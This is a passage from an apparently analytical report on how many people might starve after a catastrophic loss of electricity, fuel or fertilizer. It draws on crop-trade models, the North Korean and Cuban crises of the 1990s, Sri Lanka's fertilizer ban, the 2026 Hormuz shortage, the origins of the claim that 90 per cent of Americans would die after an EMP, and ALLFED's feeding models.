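Importers would lose food from abroad as well as from their own fields. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined the phase 2 losses with 2022 trade records for the same four crops. It reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields and added up what every importer would still receive. Most countries lost a quarter to a half of their imports. For wheat the usual loss was 20 to 30 per cent, but some African and European countries lost 40 to 60 per cent. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt lost the most wheat by weight.

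Jehn and colleagues describe this as a minimum, because they did not model export bans or the loss of ships and fuel. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest fell by 30 per cent, under their method it would export 21 tonnes and keep 49 for its own people. Its government would be more likely to ban exports and keep all 70. If all the main exporters did that, countries that depend on imported grain would get almost none, even if every port still worked.

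### Enough calories for everyone, on average

Berners-Lee, Kennelly and colleagues (2018), in *Current global food production is sufficient to meet human nutritional needs*, traced the world's crops from field to plate. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *We can feed the world if we reclaim our crops from livestock* (2018), they found that people need an average of 2,353 kilocalories a day and that the world grows 5,935 per person. Animals eat 1,738 of those kilocalories. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* estimates that half of all crop calories become available as food, because 35 per cent are lost when animals turn feed into meat, milk and eggs, and 15 per cent go to biofuel and other non-food uses.

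The next table applies different harvest losses to the 5,935 kcal. It assumes all crops decline as much as the four in the model. The middle column subtracts a third of the food for waste, roughly today's share. The last column keeps today's feed and biofuel use and subtracts nothing for waste.

| Harvest loss | If people ate everything (kcal per person per day) | If people ate everything but a third was wasted | If animals and biofuel kept their share |
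|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,940 | 3,960 | 2,970 |
| 40% | 3,560 | 2,370 | 1,780 |
| 50% | 2,970 | 1,980 | 1,480 |
| 60% | 2,370 | 1,580 | 1,190 |

With a 40 per cent loss, the world could still meet the average need of 2,353 kcal per person per day, even if people wasted a third of the food. With a 48 per cent loss, it could meet that need only if waste, seed and animal feed together took less than about a quarter of the food. With a 60 per cent loss, there would be almost no margin for these. Hungry people throw away much less food than shops and households do now, but more grain would spoil in storage without powered drying or ventilation.

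Continuing to feed animals and make biofuel would leave too little food in every case. Much of this feeding and biofuel production would probably stop quickly without any plan, because biofuel plants would have no power and farmers would slaughter animals they could not water or feed. The meat would also add to the food supply for a while.

Project Drawdown's total is lower. If today's cropland could feed 14.5 billion people, a 40 per cent loss would leave enough for 8.7 billion, slightly more than are alive today, and a 50 per cent loss enough for about 7.3 billion, roughly a billion fewer than are alive today.

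Even a shortfall of that size need not kill a billion people if everyone shared it equally. A 50 per cent loss with a third wasted leaves 1,980 kcal each a day. The volunteers in the American starvation experiment ate less than that, and all of them survived. People doing heavy farm work would lose weight on this ration, and the weakest would be more likely to die of infections. The diet would also lack some nutrients. TABLE reports that farm animals supply over three times as much vitamin A as the human-edible crops they eat contain.

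Food would be less scarce in the first year. Phase 1 losses of 15 to 37 per cent would leave at least 3,700 kcal per person per day, and the world normally holds food reserves for another four to seven months. The world would have enough food in those months, so anyone who starved would do so because it did not reach them.

### Where the spare calories are

The countries with the largest harvest losses also tend to have the most food to spare. According to Project Drawdown, people directly eat 23 per cent of the crop calories grown in the United States, compared with 84 per cent in India. If the American harvest fell by 48 per cent, the remaining 52 per cent would be more than twice what people now eat directly. If India's harvest fell by 32 per cent, the average for Asia, the remaining 68 per cent would be a fifth less than people now eat directly, even if none went to animals.

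American cities would still need grain delivered. At about 3,500 kcal per kilogram, one person needs roughly 0.7 kilograms of dry maize or wheat a day, so New York's eight million people would need about 5,400 tonnes. A freight train with a hundred wagons carries around 10,000 tonnes, enough for nearly two days, and would burn roughly 100,000 litres of diesel on the way from Iowa. By running one such train every other day, a government could keep the city alive on porridge. Without trains or lorries, people in New York would starve even though the country as a whole had enough food.

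## National experience of losing fertilizer and fuel

North Korea and Cuba lost most of their imported fuel and fertilizer in the early 1990s, when cheap supplies from the Soviet Union stopped. Only North Korea had a famine. Two later shortages were narrower. Sri Lanka banned synthetic fertilizer in 2021, and war has blocked much of the fertilizer from the Persian Gulf since February 2026.

### North Korea in the 1990s

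In 1990 North Korea had about 20 million people and little good farmland, and its farms depended heavily on fertilizer, tractors and electric irrigation pumps. In 1991 the Soviet Union began demanding payment in hard currency at world prices. North Korea had defaulted on its foreign debts and could not pay. By South Korean estimates, the North's crude oil imports fell from about 2.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 1.1 million in 1995.

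The country generated most of its electricity from coal and hydropower, but the coal mines needed power, spare parts and working railways, so each shortage made the others worse. Electricity output fell by nearly 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Fertilizer factories could not run properly without power and fuel, and by the late 1990s farmers had less than a quarter of the fertilizer they had used a decade earlier.

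North Korea's grain harvest fell from about 4.8 million tonnes in 1990 to 3.5 million in 1995, according to South Korean estimates. Before subtracting seed and spoilage, that is a drop from roughly 2,300 to 1,500 kilocalories per person a day. Unlike the world as a whole, North Korea had almost no animal feed crops that it could divert to people.

The North Korean government blamed the floods of summer 1995, which it said had displaced 5.4 million people. UN officials put the number at about 500,000. The floods did ruin crops, stored grain and coal mines, but the harvest had already dropped to 3.9 million tonnes in 1993, a year with a cold summer and no comparable floods. China had also cut its grain exports to the country in 1994.

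City dwellers depended on state rations, while farm families kept a share of the crop. The state gave priority to the army and the capital, and rations largely stopped in the industrial cities of the north-east. As a result, some of the worst hunger was in cities, unlike in Ukraine in 1932–33.

### Counting North Korea's dead

The North Korean government has acknowledged about 220,000 famine deaths from 1995 to 1998. Estimates in the millions came mainly from refugees. Courtland Robinson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 440 North Koreans in China, most of them from the north-eastern province of North Hamgyong, about deaths in their households. They estimated from the answers that the province had 245,000 excess deaths, about 12 per cent of its people.

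This rate is far too high for the country as a whole, because North Hamgyong was among the worst-hit provinces and people whose relatives were starving had more reason to flee. At that rate, the whole country would have lost about 2.6 million people.

In 2001, the demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated that there were 600,000 to 1 million excess deaths across North Korea between 1995 and 2000. They based this on surveys of child malnutrition and the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. After North Korea held a census in 2008 with UN help, they lowered their estimate to around half a million. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used the same census to estimate 240,000 to 420,000 excess deaths for 1993 to 2000. When they extended the period to 2008 and counted the broader effects of economic decline, their estimate rose to 600,000 to 850,000.

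Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of years and of the normal death rate. All the national estimates also rely on population figures from a government with reason to hide deaths. The evidence doesn't support a range narrower than 240,000 to 1 million deaths, or about 1 to 5 per cent of the population.

### Cuba after 1990

Cuba, with nearly 11 million people, lost its Soviet supplies at the same time. Its oil imports fell from about 13 million tonnes in 1989 to 6 million in 1992, and its fertilizer imports fell by about three-quarters. Tractors stood idle and blackouts lasted for much of the day. Food available per person dropped from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in the late 1980s to about 1,860 in 1993.

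Adults lost an average of about 5.5 kilograms. From late 1991, people began to lose their sight or the feeling in their hands and feet, and doctors eventually recorded more than 50,000 cases of this nerve damage (neuropathy). The most likely cause was a diet short of B vitamins, with smoking adding to the risk. In 1993 the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population. New cases soon became rare, and most patients improved. A country cut off from outside help might not have had enough tablets.

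Cuba did not have mass deaths. Among people aged 65 and over, annual deaths rose from about 48 per 1,000 in 1989 to 56 per 1,000 in 1993. Cuba had nearly a million people of that age, so this suggests about 7,000 extra deaths in 1993, or less than 0.1 per cent of the population. Infant mortality kept falling, according to official figures. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell too. Researchers have linked this partly to weight loss and to the extra walking and cycling people did for lack of petrol.

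### Why North Korea starved and Cuba did not

The losses of fuel and fertilizer were too similar to explain the difference in deaths.

| | North Korea | Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | Down more than half by 1995 | Down more than half by 1992 |
| Fertilizer | Down more than three-quarters | Down about three-quarters |
| Food | Grain harvest down 28% | Available calories down 36% |
| Growing season | One main season, then a hard winter | Most of the year |
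| Excess deaths | 1–5% of the population over several years | Less than 0.1% in 1993 |

Cuba lost a larger percentage of its food, but Cubans had started with more. In the worst year, they still ate slightly more on average than the volunteers in the American starvation experiment. An average that low is deadly if some people get much less than others, so rationing mattered too. Cuba's ration system kept working and covered everyone, with extra milk for young children.

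Cuba's climate made mistakes less harmful, because people could plant vegetables or sweet potatoes in most months and did not need heating. Cubans also put oxen back to work, roughly doubling the number of trained animals during the decade. But training oxen takes time, and farms still had some diesel in the meantime.

Cuba kept importing food, and from 1993 it broke up most of its state farms, then let farmers sell surplus food in open markets. Cubans abroad sent money home. North Korea restricted private trade and required permits for travel, but officials increasingly ignored violations. The illegal markets probably saved many lives.

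The loss of fuel and fertilizer caused North Korea's food shortage, and the government's choices turned it into a famine. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who wrote a history of the famine, argued that the country could have avoided it by importing more grain. They found that the government bought less food abroad as aid arrived, in effect using the aid to save money. Replacing the 1.3 million tonnes lost between the 1990 and 1995 harvests would have cost roughly $200 million a year at the maize prices of the time. That was a large sum for a country that earned less than a billion dollars a year from exports, but North Korea could have afforded it.

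### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

In May 2021 Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides and told farmers to switch to organic methods at once. Few had enough compost or manure to do so.

Sri Lanka's 2021 rice harvest was about 5.1 million tonnes, much the same as the year before, because most of it came from crops planted before the fertilizer ban. The main crop, sown from about September 2021 and harvested early in 2022, was 1.9 million tonnes, down 37 per cent from 3.1 million. The government had lifted the ban in November, too late for much of that crop. Production for all of 2022 was about a third below the 2021 level, although by then the country was also running out of foreign currency and fuel.

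A fall of 37 per cent is slightly more than the crop model predicted for rice after the combined loss of fertilizer, pesticides, pumps and machinery, even though Sri Lankan farmers still had most of their water and, during the main season, most of their fuel. The model may therefore underestimate losses in heavily fertilized rice, but one season under a confused policy is weak evidence.

UN agencies estimated in mid-2022 that 6.3 million Sri Lankans, 28 per cent of the population, lacked secure access to enough food. There was no famine. The country imported rice, some of it on credit from India, and protesters drove Rajapaksa from office in July.

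### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Nearly all the fertilizer that Gulf countries export leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has largely blocked since American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. Roughly a third of all traded urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertilizer, went through the strait before the war. So did nearly half of the sulphur shipped by sea, according to *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026). Factories turn sulphur into the acid they need to make phosphate fertilizer.

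A third of trade is a much smaller share of total supply, because many countries make their own fertilizer. *How Fertilizer Policies Could Exacerbate Hormuz Price Shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026) puts the blocked export capacity at about 21 million tonnes of urea a year. Urea is 46 per cent nitrogen, so this is about 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 8 per cent of what the world's farmers use. If synthetic nitrogen feeds about half of humanity, losing 8 per cent of it for a full year might reduce the world's food by up to 4 per cent. The real loss would probably be smaller, since farmers can cut back first where extra fertilizer adds least.

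UkrAgroConsult's *Global nitrogen fertilizer prices fall 1.5 times amid weak demand* reported that Middle Eastern urea reached $918 a tonne in April, then dropped to $475, roughly its price before the Iran war. India, which could afford to, had already booked a record purchase at nearly twice what it had paid two months earlier, according to Gulf Times' *Iran war fertiliser squeeze could spell trouble for next year's grain harvests*.

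The price dropped even though fertilizer exports had not recovered. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described shipments picking up after an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June. But Associated Press' *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026) shows that the recovery did not last, and Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported the fall in the region's exports at the end of October. Weak demand had helped lower the price, and some farmers were buying less because they could not afford more. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, while phosphate stayed expensive because sulphur was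 scarce.

Oil has recovered far better than fertilizer. Gulf crude exports in November were at about 80 per cent of the pre-war level, according to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). About a third of that oil avoids the strait by pipeline, and the rest goes through on tankers under American protection. Fertilizer has no comparable pipelines, and the lower value of its cargoes is probably another reason. Both kinds of ship face the same mines, but a large tanker carries around $190 million worth of oil at current prices, while a bulk carrier with 50,000 tonnes of urea carries about $24 million worth.

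### The UN plan and the estimate of 45 million

The United Nations set up a task force in March to get fertilizer ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Its head, Jorge Moreira da Silva, said in October that shipments could start within seven to ten days of an agreement between the United States and Iran. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), he asked the two countries to let five ships through a day and warned that 45 million people could face severe and acute food insecurity if countries kept missing planting seasons. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has also warned of about 45 million more people in acute hunger.

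The 45 million are people forecast to be acutely food insecure, which means that they skip meals or sell their animals and tools to eat. Most people in that condition survive. The forecast also assumes that the shortage continues. Moreira da Silva named Nepal, where officials had told him that farmers could no longer afford fertilizer, and Sudan, where food prices had doubled in six months, although Sudan's own war would have raised prices there anyway.

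The scheme had not started by mid-November. On 1 December President Trump said Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). Without an agreement, the scheme is unlikely to start soon.

### From a lost shipment to a lost harvest

Nine months into the shortage, the world has plenty of grain. On 4 December the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3 billion tonnes, 1.7 per cent less than in 2025. That would be the second-largest on record, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). It equals about a kilogram per person per day.

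This is a poor test of how much the missing fertilizer matters, because a lost shipment takes months to become a lost harvest. Urea that should have left the Gulf in November might have reached a port in December and a wheat field in February. The farmer would harvest that wheat around June 2027, and people would eat it until the middle of 2028. If the urea never ships, nobody has less bread until the second half of 2027. In Sri Lanka, the bad harvest came about nine months after the ban.

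Many farmers in the northern hemisphere had already bought fertilizer for spring 2026 when the Gulf war began. Others could draw on nutrients left in the soil or switch to crops that need less nitrogen. IFPRI used these two options to explain why world yields did not fall after fertilizer prices rose in 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security* (2026). Soil reserves shrink if farmers draw on them year after year.

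In April, FAO's *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* (2026) warned of lower yields in late 2026 and 2027. There are some early signs of this. FAO (2026) expects world production of nitrogen fertilizer to fall this year, and fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June. South Africa's maize plantings could shrink by about 10 per cent, which FAO attributes to higher costs and the risk of bad weather from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. A strong El Niño would make it hard to tell how much of any shortfall in 2027 was due to the Hormuz crisis. Food Security Portal (2026), a website run by IFPRI, described a pessimistic scenario in which the fertilizer crisis lasts into 2028.

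### Importing from a working world

In all these cases, farms elsewhere still produced food and ships could still deliver it. At its height, foreign aid helped feed about a third of North Koreans. Cuba bought grain, Sri Lanka bought rice, and the countries short of Gulf fertilizer can still buy American maize. None of these countries lost its whole electricity supply, and the Hormuz shortage has cut the world's supply of nitrogen fertilizer by less than a tenth.

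If the whole world lost 1 to 5 per cent of its people, as North Korea did, about 90 to 380 million would die. The world has more spare food than North Korea had, so losing the same inputs worldwide could kill a smaller share of people if governments distributed the food well. But a global infrastructure collapse would also stop the trains, power stations and foreign aid that kept many North Koreans alive.

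A deliberate collapse would also happen much faster. North Korea's oil imports began to fall around 1991, and deaths peaked about five years later, so families had time to plant steep hillsides, start trading or find a way into China.

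## Models of deaths in a national or global collapse

No modern country has gone a year without electricity and without help from abroad. Estimates of how many people would die therefore come from models and expert judgement. They range from almost nobody starving to nine people in ten dying.

### The claim that 90 per cent would die

The most widely quoted estimate is that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year of losing electricity. It comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulses (EMPs), bursts of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground would produce one. In the early 2000s Congress set up a commission, chaired by former presidential science adviser William Graham, to study the danger.

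The numbers first came up at a House hearing in July 2004. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, recalled that Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, had told him an attack would move the country back a century in technology, and that the population would then shrink until the older technology could support it. Bartlett guessed it might shrink by "a good two-thirds". Wood replied that the population in the late nineteenth century had been almost ten times smaller. He said that if fuel and electricity were unavailable for long enough, "we would miss the harvest, and we would starve the following winter".

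In March 2005 Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an attack might kill 90 per cent of Americans. He also said that the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout lasting more than a year was "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". The country then had about 295 million people, so 90 per cent would be about 265 million, while tens of millions could mean 7 to 30 per cent.

The best-known exchange took place at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication, which follows a North Carolina community for a year after an EMP attack. By the end of the novel, 90 per cent of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. "We think that is in the correct range,"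 Graham answered. He added that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people.

By 2015 witnesses were giving the figure without mentioning the novel or Graham's caveat. Peter Pry, a former member of the commission's staff, told a House hearing in a written statement that an EMP could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and societal collapse (*The EMP Threat*, 2015). Two months later James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds and 90 per cent, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly (*Expert*, Power Magazine).

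*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) found no published model behind the 90 per cent figure and could not confirm a primary source for it. The review also stated that Graham's testimony gave no estimate of deaths. That fits his opening statement in 2008 but overlooks his reply to Bartlett.

Wood used the 90 per cent figure three years before Bartlett brought up the novel that some critics have called its source, so the figure did not start there. The novelist may have taken it from the commission. Graham, Woolsey and Pry made their case in *Millions of Americans Could Die* (The National Interest, 2019), which quotes the 2004 and 2005 hearings.

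But the article also supports the review's criticism. Of the commission's statements about deaths that it quotes, only those spoken at hearings give percentages. The passages it quotes from the commission's 2017 reports refer only to "a large fraction" of Americans or "a majority". Bartlett, who was not a commissioner, had suggested the two-thirds figure in 2004.

### What the population of 1882 can show

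The defenders argue mainly from the size of the US population before electricity was widespread. The country had 50 million people in 1882, when the first electric grid lit part of New York, and 110 million in 1922, before most farms had electricity. Those populations are 85 per cent and 67 per cent smaller than the 330 million of 2019, and these percentages are close to both of the usual estimates.

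Wood's factor of ten was too large. The US population in 1882 was about a sixth of what it was in 2004, and a tenth would match the population of around 1860. Returning to the population of the 1880s would mean losing about 80 to 85 per cent of Americans, rather than 90.

A more serious problem is that the land could have fed more than 50 million people. The population was growing fast, and in the early 1880s American farmers exported roughly a third of their wheat. Much of the land they had not yet ploughed is now cropland.

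Wood argued more convincingly that Americans in 1882 had horses, mules, hand tools and the skill to use them, which their descendants mostly lack. A country that suddenly lost its tractors could therefore do worse for a few years than it did in 1882, even on the same land. How many people died would depend on how long its stored food lasted while farmers learned to work without machines.

### How long stored food would last

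Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long food stocks in the United States would last in a different disaster, in which every crop dies at once and nothing grows again. They would last 21 to 22 months if the disaster struck in September, when stocks are lowest because the maize and soybean harvests are about to begin, and almost 70 months if it struck in December.

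These figures assume that people get an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste 13 per cent of food instead of a third, and use no edible crops for animal feed or fuel. Richards left out food in people's homes. Crops make up most of the September stock and would last 617 days. Stored animal products and the livestock that workers could slaughter in time would add 68 days. A diet of the stored maize, soybeans and wheat would provide enough protein but too little of several vitamins, including A and B12.

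Wood's prediction that Americans would starve the winter after a missed harvest therefore underestimates the food supply. But Richards assumed undamaged infrastructure, and a blackout would ruin frozen meat and stop the ventilation that keeps grain dry. If the country lost all its animal products and half its stored crops this way, the rest would still last about ten months, and fields would keep producing some food during that time.

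Other countries have much smaller stocks. Richards compared stocks in the ten most populous countries using UN data that record how much of each crop is left just before its harvest, when stocks are lowest. Adding these amounts understates what a country has at any one time. For the United States, it gives 18 months instead of 21.

| Country | Months of stored food |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 21 |
| China | 20 |
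| United States | 18 |
| Russia | 9 |
| Mexico | 7 |
| Brazil | 6 |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh | 4 each |
| Nigeria | 3 |

Having only four months of food would be less dangerous for India in a collapse than it seems, because much of the country harvests two crops a year and many of its farmers live beside their grain. The United States has 21 months of food, but so little of it is near the people who would eat it that the stock is less useful than its size suggests. When Bartlett asked in 2008 whether the average city had a three-day supply of food, Graham said that was about what the commission had estimated.

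Moving a minimum diet would take little fuel. At 2,100 kcal each, 340 million Americans would need about 204,000 tonnes of grain a day. If trains had the same loads and fuel use as New York's grain trains, carrying it would take 20 trains and 2 million litres of diesel a day, or about a third of 1 per cent of the country's normal diesel use. Returning empty wagons and driving lorries from the railheads might multiply the fuel needed by five or ten. A government could probably find that much diesel for months. It would have more trouble finding crews, directing trains without normal signals or telephones, and getting people the water and firewood to cook dry maize.

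### A model of the American food supply

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) made what they call a first attempt to calculate how food supplies worsen as a blackout continues. They used a system-dynamics model, which tracks how quantities build up or run down over time and affect one another. Their model links the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. It can therefore include circular failures, such as when a fuel shortage stops food deliveries and hungry workers stop turning up at the refinery, which reduces the fuel supply further.

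The researchers tested the model against Venezuela's blackouts of 2019, the first of which began on 7 March and lasted about a week in some areas. The national ranchers' association said that more than 4.4 million pounds of meat, about 2,000 tonnes, spoiled in the first two days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). LatinNews' *In brief* (2019) gave the ranchers' losses as $1.4 million for meat, $1.4 million for milk and $2.8 million for cheese, with daily milk production at 23 per cent of capacity. The two meat figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply a price of only about 70 US cents a kilogram.

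Shops also failed for other reasons. The Globe Post described closed butchers, fishmongers and dairy stalls, and sellers who took only cash, which few people had. A grocer in Caracas told the Inquirer that he was ordering half his usual stock because he feared looters. Deccan Herald reported that retailers in general were ordering less, partly out of the same fear. Food supplies can therefore shrink faster than they would from the power cut alone.

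Blouin and colleagues concluded that the model predicted the Venezuelan case well. The case is a useful check on the model's predictions for the first days of a blackout, but it cannot test those for a year, because in 2019 the power came back before the country used up its fuel or missed a harvest. Venezuelans were already eating less because of a deep economic crisis, so it is hard to say how much of any shortage the blackouts caused.

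The researchers then modeled two cases in the United States. In one, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which recovers within a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. In the other, an EMP hits most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine.

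Neither result is a death toll. The condition about fair sharing also matters a great deal, because no American authority has ever rationed food to the whole country without electricity. But Blouin and colleagues show that the length of the failure can make the difference between hardship and famine, even with the same population, farms and stocks. Pry made a similar point in 2015 when he wrote that a well-protected grid could recover quickly enough to prevent mass starvation. The 90 per cent figure is therefore no guide to a two-month blackout, and even its supporters did not offer it as one.

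### Feeding everyone without industry

In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues considered a worse case, in which the whole world loses industry indefinitely and no electrical machine works. They asked whether feeding everyone would be technically possible, and deliberately left out economics and politics.

They assumed that harvests would fall by 60 per cent, based on yields from before industrial farming. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40 per cent below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70 per cent below it. Farmers would know more about fertilizer and pests than their ancestors did, but most people would have no experience of farming by hand.

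They then assumed that people would stop feeding edible crops to livestock, stop making biofuel and halve their food waste, in which case the harvest would cover 115 per cent of what humanity needs. Animals for ploughing would be plentiful, with one head of cattle for every 1.2 hectares of cropland, compared with one working animal for every 7.4 hectares on a typical pre-industrial farm. But few of those cattle have ever pulled a plough, and people would have to train them and build the ploughs.

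The food would be in the wrong places. The next table shows how much food each continent could grow per person, how long its stocks would last and how many people Cole and colleagues would relocate.

| Continent | Food grown per person (kcal a day) | Months of stored food | People moved (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 in |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 in |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | 0 |
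| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 out |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 out |
| World | 2,400 | 4.1 | 440 |

This is the strongest evidence against the argument from 1882. By these estimates, North America could grow more than twice the food its present population needs, even at the yields farmers got before they had machines.

The plan to move 440 million people is the least believable part. About 50 million Europeans emigrated overseas in the century before the First World War. The plan would send more than five times that number out of Europe before the continent's seven months of food ran out, in ships that nobody has built. Cole and colleagues say wind-powered ships could carry ten times as many people as the plan requires, citing Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016). That paper, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, found that nearly everyone's needs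 other than food, including water, shelter, medicine and transport, could be met in the short and medium term. Cole and colleagues would fill the returning ships with grain, but they thought that other food sources, such as fishing and edible crop waste, would probably make moving between continents unnecessary.

"Nearly everyone" is still compatible with many deaths. Losing dialysis, insulin and powered equipment could by itself kill roughly 1.1 per cent of Americans, and dialysis has no low-technology substitute.

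The table also gives a rough idea of what would happen if the plan failed. The 440 million are roughly the number of people their own continents could not feed at 2,100 kcal a day each. If neither people nor grain crossed the oceans, about 6 per cent of the world would have no food, even with perfect sharing within each continent. Because Asia has almost no margin, the number without food would almost double, to roughly 850 million, if harvests everywhere were a tenth smaller than Cole and colleagues assumed.

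Europe's shortage, however, may not be real. It follows from an estimate that European farms now produce seven times their pre-industrial yields and would lose the whole gain. The crop model by Moersdorf and colleagues puts Europe's loss at 44 per cent once stocks are gone, which would leave about 5,100 kcal per person instead of 1,300. Even a loss of 75 per cent, the largest fall in crop yields reported in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024), would leave nearly 2,300. For Africa the two methods roughly agree, at about 1,700 and 1,800 kcal. Whether the 280 million Europeans would need to cross the Atlantic therefore depends on whether farmers without industry would resemble the farmers of 1860 or today's farmers with few inputs.

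### Expert guesses about the long term

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared how much money spent on preparing for such a collapse would improve humanity's long-term future with how much the future would improve if money were spent on making advanced AI safe. They ran a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from a range. One version took some of its inputs from a poll at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. One of the researchers supplied the inputs for the other version.

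| Source of inputs | Chance that preparation is better value, next dollar | Chance, 30-millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Partly a conference poll | More than 99% | 88% |
| One researcher | 99% | 50% |

The percentages are weak evidence of how many people would die. Preparation could be the better use of money even if AI is much more dangerous, because almost nobody has funded preparation yet and the first dollars would achieve a lot. The inputs are also guesses, and repeating a calculation thousands of times does not make them more accurate. The researchers expected errors in the model to lower these confidence levels.

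They judged that losing industry would be unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worried more that civilisation might never recover, perhaps because people had already used up easily reached fuel and minerals, and that a volcanic eruption or asteroid might later kill the survivors. They also raised the possibility that people would cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Such a blackout would kill people in the same ways as one the AI had caused.

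David Denkenberger of ALLFED, the first author of this study, also co-wrote those by Blouin, Cole, Abdelkhaliq and their colleagues, and he commented on drafts of Richards's work. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. Given ALLFED's purpose, its researchers have naturally studied what could work more than what would probably go wrong.

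### The estimates side by side

Most of these estimates answer different questions, which explains much of the distance between them.

| Estimate | Duration | Extent | Outside help | Adaptation assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from Spain's 2025 blackout | One year | Any country | As in Spain | Very little | 0.3% die |
| Loss of medical care | Lasting | United States | None | None | About 1.1% die |
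| Wood's lower figure | Over a year | United States | Too little | Little | 7–30% die, "perhaps a great deal more" |
| Bartlett, Wood and Graham | About a year | United States | Too little | Return to a rural economy | 67–90% die |
| Blouin and colleagues, cyberattack | Weeks or months | US grid | Other countries still work | Fair sharing | Probably enough calories |
| Blouin and colleagues, EMP | One year | Most of the US | Other countries still work | Not enough to prevent famine | Famine possible |
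| Cole and colleagues | Indefinite | World | None | Hand farming, no animal feed, 440 million people moved | Enough food for all |
| The same, with no ocean crossings | Indefinite | World | None | Hand farming, no animal feed | No food for 6% |
| Richards | Permanent, but only crops fail | United States | No trade | Strict rationing | 21 months of food or more |

The two extremes, 90 per cent dead and enough food for everyone, come from different assumptions about whether food and people can reach each other, rather than different views of farming. Cole and colleagues expected worse harvests than the crop model predicts, but assumed that food would reach people or people would reach food. The 90 per cent estimate assumes that neither happens on any scale. Later in the 2008 hearing, Bartlett described a country in which almost everyone would have to walk everywhere and could talk only to the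 person next to them. Graham said the commission's tests indicated that this was accurate. If a collapse left lorries and radios working, a government could at least use whatever fuel it had.

For the United States in the first year, delivery matters far more than anything else in the table. If the power failed in September and the country harvested nothing, its stocks would still last past the following summer, provided trains could move them. If the harvest were normal but nothing moved, people in the cities would run out of food within days or weeks, and the grain in Iowa would keep alive only people who walked to it.

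If deliveries fell from three-quarters to half of the need, the death toll could rise from a few per cent of the population to most of it. On three-quarters of the 2,100 kcal, or about 1,600, most healthy adults would probably survive, as the volunteers in the American starvation experiment did for 24 weeks. If people got half and shared it equally, estimates based on the body's energy reserves suggest that a resting adult would die in five to eight months, and an active one sooner. At half the need, sharing equally could even kill more people than giving half of them full rations.

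Harvests matter more in the second year, and sooner in countries with only three or four months of food stocks. If the whole world lost industry, harvests would matter everywhere, because Cole and colleagues calculated an average of 2,400 kcal per person per day, which is only about 15 per cent above what people need.

A death toll of 90 per cent in one year is hard to reach even with pessimistic assumptions. About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, so even if everyone in the cities died, half the rural population would have to die too. Hunger alone would be unlikely to kill that many people living near the grain, in a country that began with well over a year's food. Some would also have to die of disease or violence, and none of these models calculates how many people would kill for food, hoard it or share it.

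## Field studies of violence and cooperation

Many of the highest death estimates assume that law and order would break down soon after the power failed. Sociologists have studied people's behaviour in disasters since the late 1940s and have found much more help than violence. But most of those emergencies lasted only days. The evidence from famines and sieges, in which people go hungry for months, is less reassuring.

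### What disaster researchers found

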